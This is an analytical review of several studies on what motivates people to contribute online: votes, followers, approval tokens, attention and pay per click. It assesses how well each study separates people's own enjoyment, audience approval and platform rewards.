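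The model also predicts that if posting no longer attracted followers, the share of days with a post would fall by about 5 percentage points, from 26%. So the prospect of gaining followers explains only about a fifth of the posting, even if status provides most of the enjoyment. Part of that fifth may come from users who want a larger audience because they enjoy broadcasting to it, rather than for status.

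### Votes and privileges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives users 10 reputation points when someone upvotes their answer. Points also unlock privileges, such as upvoting others' answers (15 points) and commenting anywhere (50 points). *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2024) used this system to compare the desire for recognition with the desire for privileges.

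From August 2023 to January 2024, Jiang drew a daily sample of people who had posted an answer three days earlier and gave a random half of them one anonymous upvote. The experiment included 12,182 people, most of them inexperienced, with a median of four past answers. Within three weeks, about 30% of those who received the upvote had posted another answer, compared with 26% of the others, a difference of about 0.2 in log-odds. The gap lasted at least four months, so the upvote did more than speed up answers that people would have written anyway.

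A single vote changes several things for the person who receives it. It adds points, it changes how far they are from the next privilege, and it may lead them to expect more votes for their next answer. In Jiang's model, the utility of having R points is

U(R) = γR + φq(R),

where q(R) is the number of privileges those points unlock, γ is the weight on what Jiang calls social motivation, and φ is the weight on privileges. A person tends to answer when the expected increase in U is greater than the effort of writing.

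People in the model learn from past votes what to expect. After n answers that received S upvotes in total, the expected number for the next answer is

θ(k + S)/(nθ + 1),

where k and θ describe what the person expected before posting any answers. If k is 0.5 and θ is 1, someone with 2 upvotes from 4 answers expects 0.5 for the next one, and an extra vote raises this to 0.7. For someone with 20 upvotes from 40 answers, an extra vote raises it only from 0.5 to 0.52.

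An extra vote should therefore matter most to people with few past answers. In the experiment, it raised the share who answered again by 2.5 percentage points among people with one or two past answers, 6.3 points among those with five to ten, and 3.8 points among those with more than ten. The smaller effect above ten answers fits the model, but the small effect on beginners does not, unless something else kept them from answering again.

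To separate privileges from social motivation, Jiang compared people at different distances from the next privilege. An upvote adds 10 points, so it moves someone with 70 points past the threshold at 75 and leaves them 20 points short of the next one, at 100. It moves someone with 87 points to 97, one vote short of 100. If people answered only for privileges, the upvote should discourage the first person and encourage the second. It raised the share who answered again by 4.0 percentage points among people it carried over a threshold and by 5.5 percentage points among people it brought within 10 points of one. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

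Jiang then used the model to simulate removing each motive. The share of people who contribute fell to 26% of the baseline without social motivation and to 84% without privileges. This supports Jiang's conclusion that social motivation matters more, but the percentages cannot be used to divide contributions between the two motives. Even with neither motive, random variation in effort would lead people in the model to answer about 5.5% of the time, more than a fifth of the baseline. Most of the 26% that remains without social motivation would therefore remain if privileges were removed too.

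The estimate for privileges is also very uncertain. Jiang assumes that the logarithm of φ is normally distributed across people and estimates its mean at −19.6, with a standard error of 10. A 95% interval for that mean runs from about −39 to 0, which corresponds to a typical weight anywhere from practically zero to about 1. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that about 8% of people value one more privilege above the effort of writing an answer, while 22% value the points from one upvote that highly.

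Jiang says γ, the social motivation parameter, can reflect status, altruism or a warm glow from helping. Someone who wants to be admired and someone who wants to help strangers may both write more after an upvote, the first because it shows esteem and the second because it shows that the answer was useful. Both have a high γ in the model. Enjoyment that doesn't depend on votes, such as the satisfaction of solving a puzzle, makes answering feel like less effort, so it appears in the model as a lower effort cost.

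The 26% does not estimate how many people would answer for their own reasons, because the simulation removes the desire to help along with the desire for status, and the cost term hides the enjoyment of solving puzzles. A private message saying that an answer had solved someone's problem, with no points attached, could help distinguish people who want to help from those who want recognition.

### Approval that users could exchange for coupons

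Jiang's upvote could change both the expected audience response and the distance to a privilege. A Japanese question-and-answer site made similar changes in two steps. On June 26, 2018, it began giving every user 39 tokens a week to award to posts they valued, and displayed how many each post had received. Before then, users couldn't see how well others liked a post. On September 20, the site began letting users trade received tokens for shopping coupons, at about 7 yen per token.

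In *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, Goto and Tsuru (2025) studied how these changes affected toxic language. They scored each answer by its similarity in wording to 15,342 answers that moderators had removed. To avoid counting reactions to more provocative questions, they used only questions posted before a change that users could still answer after it.

The researchers compared users they considered approval-seeking with other users in the 15 days before and after each change. Toxicity among the approval-seekers rose by 0.22 standard deviations relative to the others after the site introduced tokens, and by 0.49 after it introduced coupons. The probability that moderators removed an answer, which was about 3% before the tokens, also rose by about 1 percentage point after the tokens and 1.5 after the coupons.

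If the three-part sum is right, the two steps could in principle separate the audience's part of the reward from the platform's. Suppose a user expects a toxic answer to earn Δm more tokens than a polite one. When tokens have no cash value, the extra tokens add αΔm to the advantage of being toxic. Once tokens are worth c yen each, they add (α + κc)Δm. The difference, κcΔm, is the platform's part.

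The second result is harder to interpret. The site still displayed tokens as a sign of approval after they became worth money, so the coupons may also have drawn more attention to approval. If users wanted the money, those who didn't seek approval should have responded too, since the coupons were worth just as much to them, but their toxicity barely changed. Perhaps they did not expect toxicity to earn tokens. If they did expect it to, the coupons must have affected approval-seekers through something other than money.

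The researchers also say the two groups had similar toxicity scores just before the coupons arrived. This suggests that the effect of the tokens had worn off within three months. The 0.22 and 0.49 are therefore better read as responses to two announcements than as steps in a lasting increase.

### How well the researchers identified approval-seekers

Goto and Tsuru classified users as approval-seeking if they had a public profile on another social network, identified by a link or a matching username. About 59% of users qualified. Having a public profile is weak evidence of motive, although it does let more people see and approve of what someone posts. The site made registration easier for people who already had a social media account, so some may have reused a username for convenience.

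Goto and Tsuru tested two other explanations for the increase in toxicity. Users who disclosed personal details, such as their employer, did not become significantly more toxic than others, so being identifiable does not seem to explain the increase. Users whose public profiles had been inactive for a year also showed no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the desire for approval caused the increase, because people with inactive profiles are unlikely to be seeking it.

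The test of users with inactive profiles is less convincing than it seems. Its equation compares them with everyone else, including people with active profiles, whose toxicity had risen. If the inactive users' toxicity had stayed the same, it should have clearly fallen relative to this group's. Instead, the difference was close to zero after both changes, so the inactive users' toxicity may have risen about as much as the average for everyone else. Even a successful test could not have ruled out other differences between people who post on social media and people who do not, such as time spent online or familiarity with its style of argument.

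Toxicity rose mainly among users whose answers moderators had never removed but whose language already resembled that of known offenders. In this group, it rose by 0.11 standard deviations after the tokens and 1.28 after the coupons. The 0.11 is hard to reconcile with the increase of 0.22 for the whole sample, because no subgroup had an increase as large as 0.22.

### Misreading approval

After each change, approval-seekers' answers received more tokens from toxic users but fewer from other users and fewer in total. If the approval-seekers hoped to become generally popular, they had misjudged their audience.

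Goto and Tsuru attribute the mistake to what users saw when they visited the site. The top page showed recent answers and changed quickly, so whether a visitor saw a toxic answer there depended largely on timing. Approval-seekers did not become more toxic when the page showed no toxic answers, or only toxic answers without tokens. When it showed toxic answers that had received tokens, their toxicity rose by 0.23 standard deviations after the first change and 0.73 after the second. Goto and Tsuru call this "misperceived legitimization", because users seem to have mistaken the approval of a few for that of the whole community.

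This is good evidence that people respond to what they expect viewers to like. An observer who used actual token counts instead of these expectations would see toxicity rise as it earned fewer tokens in total, and might conclude that these users disliked approval. Tokens from toxic and non-toxic users were worth the same amount of money, so anyone who became toxic to earn coupons was probably wrong about which answers would earn more. But someone who wanted approval only from other toxic users got what they wanted.

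It is harder to tell whether the tokens released a hidden tendency to be toxic, as Goto and Tsuru say. Consider two users who both have an α of 1. One privately prefers a harsh answer by 1 point but expects it to lose 2 points of approval. The other privately prefers a polite answer by 1 point and expects harsh and polite answers to earn equal approval. Both write harsh answers 27% of the time. After seeing harsh answers earn tokens, each expects harshness to earn 2 points more approval than before, and both write harsh answers 73% of the time. Without an audience, the first user would still write harsh answers 73% of the time and the second only 27%. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a user who had been hiding hostility from one who became hostile to please others.

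Approval does not always seem to increase hostility. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) examined a thousand hateful posts on Gab, a platform where such messages are welcome, and what their writers posted next. Likes and supportive replies were followed by less toxicity in the short term, while dislikes were followed by more. Writers on Gab may already expect approval, so they may learn little from a like. But toxicity also fell after posts that got no response, so some of the decline may be a return to normal after an unusually hateful post. An experiment that assigned likes at random could rule out this explanation.

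### Attention without payment

In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) tried to isolate the desire for attention by studying Reddit, where most people post anonymously and the platform doesn't pay them. Using data on two billion posts, Srinivasan compared how much people posted before and after one of their posts entered the top fifth by upvotes. Over the following month, they posted 183% more per day than people whose posts had not done so well. The first 20 upvotes increased posting substantially, but the next 200 added much less.

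Popular posts can coincide with other changes, such as improving skill, so Srinivasan also ran an experiment. About a thousand automated accounts added three or six comments written by a language model to randomly chosen people's posts. Among the 90,000 people Srinivasan tracked, those who received three comments posted 15% more over the next week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to downvote them or accuse their authors of being bots. Comments that other users liked increased posting and comments they disliked reduced it, but this comparison is less reliable than the main results because Srinivasan did not randomly assign other users' reactions.

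Anonymity largely rules out money and fame, but it does not isolate the audience's part of the reward, because upvotes on Reddit also bring reach and privileges. The six-comment result shows that more reactions do not always mean a better audience response. Because upvotes have a diminishing effect, m should not simply count them. If every upvote counted equally, α would be too low for people who usually get three and too high for people who usually get three hundred.

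Srinivasan infers from the extra posting that people value attention, but acknowledges that if social media is addictive, this inference would overstate how much attention benefits them. The experiment cannot show whether wanting attention is a goal or a bias.

### Unequal responses to engagement

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyzes an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in 2021. Twitter randomly selected a third of them and, for two weeks, multiplied their posts' relevance scores by 16, which moved the posts up in other people's feeds. These users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, compared with 269 for the rest. But the median was 8 in both groups, so the boost greatly increased engagement for a minority and did little for most users.

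Over the next two weeks, the boosted users spent about six minutes more on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1%. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated that each additional like, reply or retweet led users to spend an average of 8.4 more seconds on Twitter, and more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%. These highly responsive users tended to have more followers and older accounts but to visit less regularly. Receiving more engagement also led people to post more and to like more of other people's posts.

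These estimates depend heavily on the method. A simpler calculation that assumes everyone responds equally gives only 0.8 seconds per reaction. Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer the larger estimate because both the boost and people's responses varied. Their method predicts each person's response from earlier behavior, so it shows which kinds of people respond most but cannot measure any one person's α directly. Someone may also respond strongly because the extra likes were a surprise, not because they care more about likes.

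Twitter changed its ranking, which belongs to the platform's part of the reward. But users could see only the reactions to their posts, not how often Twitter showed them, so the experiment is more informative about the audience than about the platform. Some users may also have gained followers, which could have encouraged them to post even if they didn't care about likes. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic evidence that this distorted their results, but say they cannot rule it out without another experimental group.

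### Pay per click for news writers

The experiments on followers, votes and attention show that a larger or more appreciative audience can lead people to post more. In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) instead changed how freelance writers at a Kenyan news site were paid and observed what they chose to write. The writers could cover any topic and submit as many articles as they liked. The site randomly assigned 146 of them to one of two pay schemes for five months from September 2017. One group kept earning about a dollar per published article, and the other earned an amount that depended on how many people viewed each article.

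Writers on the pay-per-click contract increased the share of their articles about politics by 33 percentage points and reduced the share of local news by 19 points. They used 17% fewer positive words in headlines, and the text of their articles became more negative. Views per article tripled, but the writers published 74% fewer articles and earned 49% less overall.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a platform's rewards change what people make. Under the old contract, the site paid the same amount for every published article, so writers chose between a political story and a local one based on their own preferences, the response they expected from readers, and practical matters such as effort. Pay per click added a financial reason to choose the story with more readers. The audience's part of the reward should have stayed about the same, because both groups wrote for the same site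 and each writer's public profile displayed view counts under either contract. Readers also had little reason to know how the site paid its writers, so they were unlikely to admire a writer less for working for money.

The comparison therefore resembles the cook's move from friends-only videos to the public feed. The researchers could estimate κ from it if they also knew how much more each writer expected to earn from a political story. It doesn't separate the writers' own interest in local news from their wish to please local readers, because the writers had both motives under both contracts.

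The size of the shift may not apply elsewhere, for two reasons. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the result of the August 2017 presidential election and ordered another election for October, so political stories had an unusually large audience. Local reporters who expected few clicks may also have published less, so some of the shift may reflect a change in who was writing.

The drop in the number of articles came mainly from writers who disliked risk, while writers who liked it changed little. When the site let another 71 writers choose their contract, only about 31% chose pay per click, and some who could have attracted many readers kept the fixed fee. The expected payment alone doesn't determine g, because two writers who expect the same earnings may value an uncertain payment differently. An observer who ignored this could mistake a dislike of risk for a lack of interest in money.

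### Which motives each study separates

None of these studies observed the same people without an audience or asked them what response they expected from each act. Estimates of the performers' own utility therefore depend on assumptions about its form.

| Study and change | Own utility | Audience | Platform | What remains merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and Stephen: up to 100 new followers | Inferred from an assumed curve | Grew in size | No payment | Enjoyment of posting and enjoyment of being heard |
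| Jiang: one anonymous upvote | Partly hidden in effort cost | Expected votes rose | Distance to next privilege changed | Helping, warm glow and status |
| Goto and Tsuru: visible tokens | Not measured | Approval became visible | No payment | Hidden hostility and hostility adopted to please others |
| Goto and Tsuru: coupons for tokens | Not measured | Tokens still showed approval | Tokens gained a cash value | Desire for approval and desire for money |
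| Srinivasan: three or six added comments | Not measured | Received more comments | No payment, but attention can bring reach | Attention and reach |
| Mummalaneni and colleagues: higher ranking | Not measured | Reacted more often | Gave more reach, which users couldn't see | Likes and possible new followers |
| Balbuzanov and colleagues: pay per click | Present under both contracts | Present under both contracts | Pay depended on views | Own interests and the wish to please readers |
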